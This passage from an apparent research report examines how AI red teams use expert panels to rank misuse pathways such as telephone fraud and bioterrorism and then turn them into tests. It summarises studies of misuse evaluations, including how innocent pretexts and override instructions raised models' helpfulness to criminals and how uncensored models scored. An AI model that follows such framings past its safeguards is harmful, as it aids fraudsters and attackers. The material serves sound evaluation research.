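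Averaging experts' probabilities gives the wrong result when the experts hold independent evidence. In the essay's example, two experts start from an even chance, and each finds separate evidence that brings them down to 25%, or three to one against. Together their evidence is nine to one against, so the combined probability should be 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. Had they started at 10% and each risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. A team therefore needs to know what each expert believed beforehand and which evidence they share, and it can learn that only from written reasons.

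### Weighting experts by their record

These three rules treat the six experts as equals. The Classical Model, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) trace to Cooke's work between 1987 and 1991, gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well. It measures this skill with seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know, or will soon learn, but the experts do not.

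Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who judges uncertainty well will, over many questions, find 5% of true values below the low figure, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the shares actually observed on M seed questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is

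D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and a share of zero adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch of at least D by chance. Statisticians read it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Very wide ranges would make good calibration easy and useless, so the method also rewards precision. The organisers take the span of all the experts' answers, usually extended by 10% at each end, and work out what fraction of it lies in each of an expert's four intervals. With these fractions as r₁ to r₄,

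information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2, and percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. An expert's weight is then

weight = (calibration × information) / (sum of the same product over all experts)

A fictional exercise from TU Delft, a Dutch university, has three experts and five seed questions:

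| Expert | True values within the range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43.4% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 56.6% |

Expert 1 gave the most precise answers but was wrong every time, and so receives almost no weight. Expert 3 missed one more question than Expert 2 but receives more weight, because Expert 3's ranges were much narrower.

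Evidence from earlier panels gives some reason to weight experts by performance. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in past studies had calibration scores below 0.05, a common threshold for poor calibration. Only 6.7% of combinations of experts, including equally weighted ones, scored that low. In the 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, the performance-weighted combination was clearly better calibrated in 51%, the equally weighted one in 8%, and neither was clearly better in the rest. These comparisons are biased towards weighting because they use the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result. However, Hanea and Nane cite other work that confirmed the advantage on questions that were not used to set the weights. They also accept that equal weights often do well when a team wants only a best estimate and not a range.

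With few seed questions, small differences between experts' answers can change the weights a lot. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions but different middle values on four, where one expert's were exactly right. The scoring rule counts an exact match as falling in the interval below the middle value, so that expert scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such a gap, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so the less accurate expert would get about twice the influence. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more.

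Good seed questions are hard for a red team to find. Asking experts to predict the new model's scores on unpublished tests would reward those who know about models, but they may know little about criminals. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill on one kind of task to carry over to another. The method as normally used also needs quantities on a continuous scale, so the team would have to ask, for instance, how many attacks in a thousand would succeed instead of whether the model is dangerous.

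The weights would matter a great deal for pathway B. If the two worried experts had equal weights and A stayed near 2%, B would rank first once their combined weight exceeded about an eighth of the total, which is less than the third they get when all experts are weighted equally.

Averaging experts' percentiles can also hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert gives values of 5, 15 and 25 for three percentiles, and another gives 40, 50 and 60 for the same three. Averaging each pair produces 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a range centred on a value that both experts think unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps both peaks, which preserves the disagreement. Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging percentiles, and found that doing so produced a larger prediction error with equal weights than with performance weights.

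### Definitions, facts and values

Four experts put the chance that B is dangerous at 0.2% or less, and two put it at 10% or more. Nobody on the panel believes either of the averages, 5.1% and 0.7%. This split is itself a result, and the team should find out what caused it before relying on any average.

The easiest explanation to check is that the experts are answering different questions. The team can describe a few concrete incidents and ask all six experts which ones count as serious harm. Suppose the expert who said 20% had been counting minor incidents, and answers 1% once everyone uses the same definition. The mean for B then falls to 1.9%, and A ranks first under all three averages.

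Experts can also give the same answer while meaning different things by it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, the points at which an AI system should trigger further precautions. The work came from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Two of the five most popular statements were that thresholds should be "future-proof" and "enforceable". Schuett and colleagues concede that "future-proof" could mean either robust to new technology or frequently updated. Some respondents may also have read "enforceable" as a property of the threshold, and others as a call for legal powers.

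If experts still disagree after agreeing on a definition, the team can ask each of them what observation would change their estimate. Experts who disagree about facts should be able to name one, such as a trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it. Dividing the question also helps. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, a Delphi study conducted after the US government had suspended funding for some influenza research, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked biosecurity experts about the likelihood of a bioweapons attack. They distinguish the likelihood that bioweapons will threaten national security from the degree to which legitimate research is at risk of misuse, and describe this type of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty". Two experts could agree that an attack is likely but disagree about whether published research would play any part in it. For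 a red team, the second question becomes whether the AI model would play any part, and this is the question a test can address.

The team can expose a difference in values by asking all the experts to assume the same facts. For example, it might ask them to assume that one pathway has a 10% chance of killing ten people and another a 0.01% chance of killing 10,000. Both have an expected toll of one death. Experts who still rank them differently are giving different weight to rare disasters, and no test of the model will resolve that disagreement. The developer or a regulator has to decide how much weight rare disasters should get, and should do so openly instead of relying on an average of the experts' rankings.

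### Disagreement between groups

An overall average can also conceal a division between professions. Schuett and colleagues compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were the largest differences:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use the computing power spent on training to identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
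| Set separate thresholds for openly available models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Weak model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The average score for the use of computing power across all respondents was 0.68, which looks like mild support, although the private sector leaned slightly against. Only about a fifth of those who gave a sector worked in private companies, so their view hardly affects the average. A panel with more company staff could have produced a different "expert view".

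The groups may differ in knowledge, interests or both. Whether evaluations are weak is largely a factual question, and companies run many of the evaluations. Notification is more a question of what companies ought to do, and they would bear the burden. The survey data cannot separate these explanations. The comparison also selects the widest gaps from 98 statements, which tends to make them look wider than they would in a repeat survey. Respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, with an average score of 1.54, the second-highest agreement in the survey.

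An average near the middle of the scale is also hard to interpret because it can come from people who are indifferent, people who don't know, or two opposing camps whose answers cancel out. Schuett and colleagues offered "I don't know" as a separate answer, and 13.7% chose it for the statement that there should be at least two tiers of computing thresholds. Answers to the statement that some thresholds should be based on computing power averaged 0.28 and had the widest spread in the survey. A red team should report "don't know" answers and the spread alongside every average, and break both down by the experts' professions.

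### How a consensus rule loses a warning

Some panels keep only the items that a set share of members support. Suppose the red team keeps a pathway if at least 75% of the experts give it a 1% chance or more of being dangerous. All six experts do so for pathway A but only two for pathway B, so B is dropped, and a manager who reads the final report never learns that a third of the panel gave B at least a 10% chance of being dangerous.

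The rule treats the two warnings as noise, but the virus example shows that a minority may be the people who looked something up. The four low answers may also be weaker evidence than they seem if those experts share a source and therefore an error. But a team that tested everything that worried anyone would soon run out of testers. A workable compromise is to let any two experts keep a pathway under review if they give a reason that the others can examine. The team can then drop the pathway only after someone answers that reason in writing.

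Consensus can also mean agreeing on a procedure. In the Classical Model, the experts and organisers agree beforehand on a scientific method of combining the answers, and nobody has to pretend to accept the resulting number. Hanea and Nane call this "rational consensus". They add that an expert with zero weight still contributes, because that expert's answers help set the range of the combined distribution. The combined figure may still not show why the expert disagreed, so the team needs to publish the individual answers too.

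### Why the riskiest pathway may not be the best one to test

Even an undisputed ranking by risk does not settle what to test, because a test result helps the developer only if it could change what the developer does. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, in any unit, and that using safeguards that fully block the pathway causes a loss of 5. Let p be the probability, before any test, that the model is dangerous.

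Without a test, the developer can release the model unprotected, at an expected cost of 100p, or add the safeguards for 5, and will choose whichever is cheaper. With a perfect test, it pays for the safeguards only if the model turns out to be dangerous, at an average cost of 5p. The saving is

value of a perfect test = min(100p, 5) − 5p

At p = 0.1, the developer would add safeguards without a test, at a cost of 5. A perfect test lowers the average cost to 0.5, so it is worth 4.5. At p = 0.5, the developer would again add safeguards without a test, but the model would need them half the time. The test therefore lowers the average cost only to 2.5, so it is worth 2.5. Testing is less useful for the more dangerous pathway because the sensible decision is already fairly clear. A perfect test is worth most, 4.75, at p = 0.05, where the developer otherwise has no reason to prefer either choice.

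Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Probability of danger before testing | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 5.1% | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 |

If the starting probability that the model is dangerous is 50%, a clean result from this test still leaves an 18% chance of danger. Safeguards are worthwhile above 5%, so the developer should add them whatever the result, and the test can't change the decision. The same is true of any starting probability above about 19%. At a starting probability of 0.2%, even a positive result raises the chance of danger only to 1.6%, which is too low to justify safeguards.

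The table also shows how much the experts' disagreement over pathway B matters. If we use the median of 0.2%, testing B is hardly worthwhile, but if we use the mean of 5.1%, it is worth more than three times as much as testing A, even with the imperfect test.

These results generously assume that the test costs nothing and causes no delay, that the costs are known and equal for every pathway, that the model is either dangerous or safe, and that the developer acts on the result. The largest assumption is that safeguards always work. If they might fail, a pathway with a 50% chance of danger is still worth testing, but the red team should attack the safeguards rather than test the underlying model's capability. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a test may reveal which safeguard to build.

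### Tracing a total to its causes

Once the team has chosen a pathway, a risk model that multiplies several factors can help it decide which part to test. In the invented telephone fraud example, AI multiplied the number of swindlers by 1.5, the calls each one made by 4 and the success rate by 1.5, so annual harm rose from $1 million to $9 million.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one factor at a time. Starting from the world without AI, extra swindlers alone add $0.5 million, extra calls $3 million and better persuasion $0.5 million. These add up to $4 million, half of the actual increase. The other half arises because the factors multiply one another, and the method assigns it to none of them. Starting instead from the world with AI and removing one factor at a time gives three reductions that add up to $12.75 million, more than the whole increase.

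Shapley analysis, which comes from game theory, averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. Extra calls add $3 million if they come first, $4.5 million if one other change has already happened, and $6.75 million if both have. The calls come first, second and third equally often among the six possible orders, so their share is the average of these amounts, $4.75 million. The same calculation gives the extra swindlers and the better persuasion $1.625 million each, so the three shares add up to $8 million.

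This attribution explains the model's total, so it is only as good as the numbers in the model. The factor that accounts for the largest share of the increase is also not always the best one to test. Suppose the team is fairly sure that a scammer with AI makes between 180 and 220 calls, close to the assumed 200, but the success rate, assumed to be 3%, could be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Varying the number of calls across its range moves the total between $8.1 million and $9.9 million, while varying the success rate moves it between $6 million and $18 million. The team would therefore learn more from testing how persuasive the AI is, even though calls account for most of the increase.

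### Many small estimates or one large one

This kind of attribution is possible only with a model built from parts, which is one reason to ask experts many narrow questions, as SaferAI does. Narrow questions also let the team see where the experts disagree. However, the team must then combine the answers, and that step can go wrong even when each answer is reasonable.

Suppose an attack has six steps and the estimate for each is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product of the six estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.9. If all six err in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 4.8. An expert's single overall estimate that is typically off by a factor of three would be less accurate than the product if the errors are independent, but more accurate if they all run the same way. The choice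 between estimating each step and estimating the whole attack therefore depends largely on whether the same people, with the same assumptions, would estimate every step.

Simple chains also ignore links between the factors. For example, an easy fraud attracts more swindlers, and banks add defences after heavy losses. An expert who answers one overall question may allow for both, at least roughly. A modeller can add such links to the chain, but each one needs another estimate, which the experts may find harder than the original questions. An overall question also lets experts use what they may have learned from weeks of using a new model, even if it doesn't fit into a chain of questions about benchmark scores.

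GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides bioterrorism into stages with a six-parameter model. It draws on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with biology and biosecurity experts. A red team could ask one panel to estimate each step and another to estimate the overall risk, so that neither estimate anchors the other. If the results differ widely, the team should ask both panels which route the steps leave out, or which step the second panel overlooked, before using either number.

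## Turning a ranked pathway into test cases

To test a model for something as broad as telephone fraud, a red team needs test cases, each a specified task or sequence of prompts with a rule for scoring the result. Turning a ranked pathway into test cases involves a series of choices, and each can drop something that mattered to the experts.

### From pathway to decision

Suppose the panel has ranked telephone fraud third, so the red team will test it. The team first writes a risk scenario, a concrete instance of the pathway that specifies the actor, target, means and outcome. It then picks a step where the AI model might help, names the capability needed there, and looks for a way to measure it. This is usually a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task used to estimate the dangerous capability. The team also needs to decide how to score the task and what result would change what the developer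 does. The table shows these choices for one invented test.

| Choice | For the telephone fraud | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | An AI model helps swindlers defraud people by telephone | The experts' reasons, if the testers receive only the rank |
| Risk scenario | A swindler with little technical skill poses as a bank and asks a pensioner to move savings | Other versions, such as calls posing as a relative |
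| Step where the model might help | Keeping the conversation going once the victim has doubts | Help with other steps, such as making more calls |
| Capability needed | Answering objections convincingly, aloud and without delay | Voice and speed, if the testers write down only "persuasion" |
| Proxy task | The model exchanges text messages with volunteers who play bank customers | Fear, real money and the sound of a voice |
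| Scoring rule | Share of volunteers who agree to a transfer, compared with a human caller using a script | Help that makes a human caller better without replacing the caller |
| Result that changes a decision | If the model beats the script by ten percentage points, the developer delays its voice feature | Any effect on the release, if nobody agreed the figure beforehand |

The experts' reasons are the easiest thing to lose when a ranking is turned into test cases. If the experts ranked the fraud third because AI would multiply the number of calls, a model's low score on a persuasion test would not address their concern. The testers therefore need the written reasons as well as the ranking, so they can check whether each main reason has a test case.

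A team short of time may instead start from an existing test and ask which step of the pathway it bears on. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) links its tests of hazardous biological knowledge, including a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, mainly to the ideation and design phases. Reusing such a set takes little effort, but the scores provide very little information about later phases. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, recommends matching tasks to the individual steps of a pathway, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete all of it. It also recommends precisely specified human baselines.

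The team should write down which results would decide the question before it runs the test, because people who have already seen a score can usually find a reason to call it acceptable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

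### The UK study of fraud and cybercrime

The UK AI Security Institute has published an unusually detailed account of such a conversion. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked in five stages:

1. They read model documentation, research papers and reports on consumer trends to find functions that criminals might use, and settled on advanced reasoning and web search.
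2. They divided the crime into six stages: planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement and execution, evasion, and scaling.
3. They chose three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each has a version for a criminal with few technical skills, a technically skilled criminal, and an organised group.
4. They wrote two prompts for each stage of the crime, an opening request and a follow-up. Each prompt has an openly criminal version and a version with an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security presentation.
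5. They wrote the scoring rules, called rubrics.

The researchers combined three scenarios, three actor types, six stages, two prompts and two framings into 216 prompts, arranged in sequences of twelve. They ran the sequences on 14 language models, varying how much some models could reason and whether to add an instruction meant to override the safeguards. This gave 20,088 distinct evaluations, each run five times. The total is large because there were many settings, but it covers only three kinds of fraud.

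### What the experts did

Mai and colleagues justify the three scenarios with British figures. Romance fraud costs £106 million a year, identity fraud makes up 59% of reported cases, and chief-executive fraud causes an average loss of more than £10,000. Each figure is a good reason to care about that crime, but nobody could use them to rank the three against one another or against a fourth kind of fraud, because one is a yearly total, one is a share of cases and one is a loss per case.

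The researchers also took feedback on the choice from law enforcement and policy experts. An appendix describes workshops at six points: the risk model, the scenarios, the actor profiles, the prompts, the rubrics and the calibration of the scoring. At each workshop, the organisers briefed the group and presented draft material, and the group then discussed its concerns and prioritised changes. For the scenarios, the experts confirmed that the selected set covered varied attacks and victims, and assessed whether they "represented priority threats".

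The experts were therefore validating a selection. Mai and colleagues say the group ranked changes to the drafts, but they describe no formal ranking of the threats. A detective who agreed that romance scams were a priority might still have ranked investment fraud higher if asked. The appendix doesn't report the number of experts, any rejected scenarios or individual ratings, so readers can't tell how much the workshops changed the selection. The experts' influence on the tests themselves is easier to see. They suggested changes to make the prompts more realistic, supplied examples for the rubrics and scored sample answers.

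Expert time also limited the selection to three scenarios, because each one needed expert validation. Mai and colleagues note that more common types, such as document forgery, might have given different results. When they based the risk model on British law, they had already excluded fraud by abuse of position and fraud by failing to disclose information, because they thought AI was unlikely to help with either. That may be right, but a panel rating pathways would normally make this kind of judgement about uplift.

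### Scores and findings

One rubric measures actionability, or whether an answer contains material a criminal could use. The other measures information access, or whether the answer gathers information better than a basic web search. Both run from 1 (a refusal) to 6. For actionability, 2 means generic information, 3 means a draft that needs more work, and 4 means material ready for immediate use.

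The researchers used GPT-4.1 for the grading after comparing its scores with those of human experts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on actionability was 0.72 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.85 among the experts themselves. For information access, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. Mai and colleagues later list weaker agreement on information access as a limitation, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A more serious weakness is that nobody carried out the web searches. The experts judged from experience what a criminal could find online, so the study does not measure uplift directly.

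The models gave little practical help. For actionability, about 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For information access, the figures were 67.5% and 7.5%. An innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The added instructions meant to override safeguards made almost no difference. Two "uncensored" models, which developers had modified to remove their safeguards, were more helpful, with 22.5% of their answers scoring at least 4 for actionability and 10.7% for information access.

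The AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes almost all the high scores to open-weight models (those anyone can download) with weakened or missing safeguards. The published percentages make this doubtful. The two uncensored models account for roughly one in fifteen evaluations, so they could have produced at most about a quarter of the high actionability scores and a tenth of the high information-access scores. The claim could still hold if the institute counts some ordinary open-weight models as having weak safeguards. Whether it holds matters to a red team because a developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

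The actor types had little effect on the scores. This doesn't show that skill is unimportant, because the test ends when the model has answered, and an organised group and a novice differ mainly in what they can do with an answer. Mai and colleagues also wrote prompts for all six stages of the crime, but their published analysis compares only models, scenarios, actors and framings. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models helped more with falsification or with evasion, which a developer would need to know to decide where to add safeguards.

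The study covers text only, so it doesn't test the spoken conversation in the team's telephone fraud case. Mai and colleagues note that much reported AI fraud involves images and video. The study also fixed its prompts in advance, whereas a real criminal would adapt each request to the previous answer. All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the reassuring result does not extend to later ones. For security reasons, the institute has not published its detailed mapping of model abilities to stages of the crime, and it shares the prompts and full rubrics only with verified researchers. Outsiders can copy the procedure but can't check whether a given prompt fits its stage.

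### Earlier tasks for scientific assistance

The fraud study builds on a format that the institute had developed for laboratory science. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink designed the format, described in *Long-Form Tasks*, as a cheaper substitute for an uplift study, which compares people who do a task with a model to people who have only the internet. In a long-form task, a model writes step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and a second language model grades them using a rubric written by experts. The score, from 0 to 10, represents how likely the instructions are to work. A score of 5 or more counts as feasible, and a lower score means the instructions lack something essential.

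The published example is a request for instructions to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide. The automatic grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. Human experts then regraded a small sample of "feasible" answers from the models tested and downgraded more than 70% of them, often because an answer left out a component the rubric required. If that rate held for all of o1-preview's "feasible" answers, and every downgrade took an answer below 5, the cutoff for "feasible", its share of feasible answers would fall from 86% to about a quarter.

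The experts in this check applied the rubric literally, so their marks don't show whether the missing name would have made the experiment fail. Pencharz and colleagues would ask them that, then either drop the requirement or state it more clearly. The rubric therefore contains a second set of expert judgements, made by a small group and separate from the ranking. If the group overlooked a valid method, an answer that uses it gets a low score. The grader also stops at the first missing requirement, which hides how well the model would have done on later steps. Pencharz and colleagues suggest scoring each step separately, which a team would need to do to find out where a model helps.

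They also doubt that good written instructions predict success in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is working out why an experiment failed. The telephone fraud test has the same problem when volunteers type instead of talking, because the test then differs from the pathway it stands in for.

### An argument for each link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole conversion from pathway to test cases as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template is for a developer who wants to show that a model cannot significantly increase cyber risk. It breaks this claim into risk scenarios, each with an actor, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national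 infrastructure.

The developer can't test that directly, so the template uses two sets of hacking puzzles instead, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. If the model can't raise the person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer claims that the model provides no significant uplift in this scenario.

The developer must then defend each substitution by arguing that the puzzles predict success in a real attack and that the pass mark separates one level of attacker from the next. Goemans and colleagues prefer to set pass marks through experiments with people of each skill level, but they also accept expert estimates of how such people would score. For each claim, the developer lists "defeaters", or ways the claim could be false. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick puzzles the model does badly on, or governments might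 keep relevant attack methods secret.

The template starts from the easiest scenarios rather than the most dangerous ones. Developers test at least the scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks which are easy for people are also easy for models. Google DeepMind's cyber evaluation gives some reason to doubt that, since the model it tested did much better at operational security than at reconnaissance. A panel's ranking would be a useful check because it could show that the easy scenarios leave out a pathway the experts consider serious.

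Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some claims they can't support, including that they have identified every relevant aspect of the puzzles. They offer no test for new kinds of attack, and rely instead on monitoring after release and a plan for responding quickly. The template shows what a developer would have to argue, but contains no results for an actual model. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

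### From a test result back to a risk

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. Luca Righetti, who wrote GovAI's report on bioterrorism, attempts a numerical estimate anyway, for epidemics that individuals or groups of up to five people cause deliberately. His model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = number of actors × laboratory success × operational success × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

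Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and everyone else, where the groups differ. He then supposes that a model has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, access to the model raises the share of graduates who complete a virology laboratory task by ten percentage points. In the second, a panel of judges rates the attack plans that graduates make with the model's help as satisfactory. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, before any safeguards.

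Much of this increase comes from assumptions that neither test would check. Righetti assumes that the model also helps people with doctorates and people without degrees, and that more people try because they know their chances have improved. Multiplying his central estimates comes close to his published results and shows what each assumption adds:

| Assumptions included so far | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
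|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.16% |
| Trial result: graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success of people with doctorates rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

When the changes are added in this order, the trial result accounts for about a third of the increase and the greater willingness to try accounts for nearly half. A different order would change these shares, but a trial of laboratory skill would still not measure willingness. The attack-planning test does not affect the calculation, because Righetti leaves operational success unchanged. He assumes that better planning is roughly offset by the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage. His results table labels the operational figures as the share of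 people caught or stopped, but his totals for capable actors fit only if those figures are success rates.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their similar estimates only weakly confirm his. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would try and on whether known pathogens could cause an epidemic. His 90% range for the yearly chance after both tests runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

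He concludes that passing both tests would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and probably call for targeted safeguards. But that definition is about the size of the harm, and his model only counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, so any of them would qualify regardless of the test results. His estimates are more useful for comparing a safeguard's benefit with its cost.

SaferAI's curves relate benchmark scores to each factor and, unlike Righetti's scenarios, also give a value for results between "no help" and "passed". But they require many estimates. With 20 factors and five capability levels, each expert would make 100 estimates per round, so Murray and colleagues spread the two rounds over a longer period instead of holding one meeting.

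### A record from proposal to retest

A team can find out how much of the experts' advice reached a test by keeping a record for every pathway at five stages. The table lists what the record should contain and compares this with what the fraud study published.

| Stage | What to record | What the fraud study published |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Every pathway suggested, with its source and evidence | Types of evidence consulted, but no full list of candidates |
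| Selected | Individual ratings, the rule for combining them, objections, and a reason for each rejection | Three scenarios, figures on their impact, and a description of expert feedback |
| Specified | Scenario, step, capability, task, scoring rule, and the result that would change a decision | Stages, actor types and a summary of the rubrics, but no deciding result |
| Tested | Model version, settings, scores for each step, and a human baseline | Models, settings and scores, but no scores by stage and no web-search baseline |
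| Reranked | The new rank, and the result or argument that moved it | No new ranking |

The team with twelve pathways would open twelve records and complete the "tested" stage for three of them. The other nine are still useful because they record why the team left those pathways out, and a later result may undermine one of those reasons. When a test finds little danger, the team should state in the "reranked" entry whether it trusts the proxy and how hard the testers pushed the model.

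No organisation appears to have published a complete chain of this kind. Mai and colleagues document the specification and testing stages well but give few details of the selection. Goemans and colleagues set out the links between a scenario and a test but do not run one, and Righetti traces the consequences of a hypothetical result. An institute has reason to keep its prompts secret, but outside checks are still possible. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent body and include its statement in the public report. Their reporting standard would not complete the chain either, because its checklist begins with the threat model and has no item on how the developer chose it, so a developer could satisfy every item without mentioning the nine pathways it never tested.

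## What government institutes and developers have disclosed

To trace a test back to the experts behind it, an outsider needs to know who they were, what question they answered and how the organisation combined their answers. In official documents, organisations often disclose only that they work with experts, so readers can't tell whether the consultation was careful or brief and informal.

None of the government bodies and developers discussed below appears to have published a Delphi panel, an expert survey or an IDEA session that decided what its red team tests. They have disclosed other parts of the process. The European Commission has ordered expert workshops and specified what they must produce. The UK's AI Security Institute has explained how it breaks some risks into testable parts, and Meta has published scenarios from its threat modelling.

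### The European Commission's workshops

The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the office hires contractors for technical help. The Commission's 2025 tender, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides this work into six lots. Five cover areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents.

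In the five risk areas, contractors organise several workshops with the AI Office. The workshops must produce a risk model, risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds, which inform the evaluations. The contractors' other tasks vary by lot and include developing evaluation tools private to the Commission, fitting public evaluations into the same framework, and doing red teaming and uplift studies on request.

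For the biological pathway, this sequence should make the participants agree on who the attacker is and how much help from a model would be too much before anyone writes a test. The threshold could also have serious consequences for a developer. The European Commission says the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model, and that the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards or restrict the model's availability. A developer facing such a request would want to know how the workshop set the threshold.

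The tender notice describes the workshops' outputs but not their method. It sets no minimum number of experts, does not require private estimates and gives no rule for handling disagreement. A contractor could therefore meet the description with either a three-round Delphi panel or a single afternoon of discussion.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the four types of weapon, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. The consortium promises threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies, and assessments of frontier models.

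The announcement names the organisations involved but not the people who will attend the workshops. The consortium seems to have plenty of people who understand models and test design. Only two of the six organisations, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, are listed for their knowledge of the weapons themselves, and none is listed for experience of investigating attackers. The AI Office organises the workshops jointly with the contractors, so it could fill that gap by inviting police or intelligence specialists.

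SaferAI and GovAI have both published risk models built from separate expert estimates, so the workshops may well use a structured procedure and may also carry over assumptions from that earlier work. By early October 2026, eight months after FAR.AI's announcement, no risk model, scenario or threshold from the workshops appeared to be public.

The European Commission has disclosed more about how it selects experts for a different workshop. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited applications for an online meeting, tentatively scheduled for 15 July, about the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. Applicants needed experience of conducting high-quality evaluations, a record of influential writing on AI governance, or both. Existing members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators with a clear focus on the topic only had to state their membership. People could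 join that network by taking part in one of two earlier workshops, in December 2024 and April 2025. The Commission says more than 70 organisations attended the first.

Most bodies publish less than this about how they select experts. But these selection rules favour people who already evaluate models or write about doing so. A laboratory biologist who has never published on AI would struggle to qualify, and Olvera's interviews suggest that such people often understand biological risks best. Their absence hardly matters for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications, but the same rules would be a poor way to choose a panel on hazard pathways. Evaluators also have a direct interest in the qualification rules, which will decide who may work as an evaluator.

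### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to following a structured process to identify a model's systemic risks, and to developing scenarios for each one. They must then gather model-independent information, evaluate the model, and model and estimate the risk. A forecast of how many criminals will soon have access to capable models would be one example of model-independent information.

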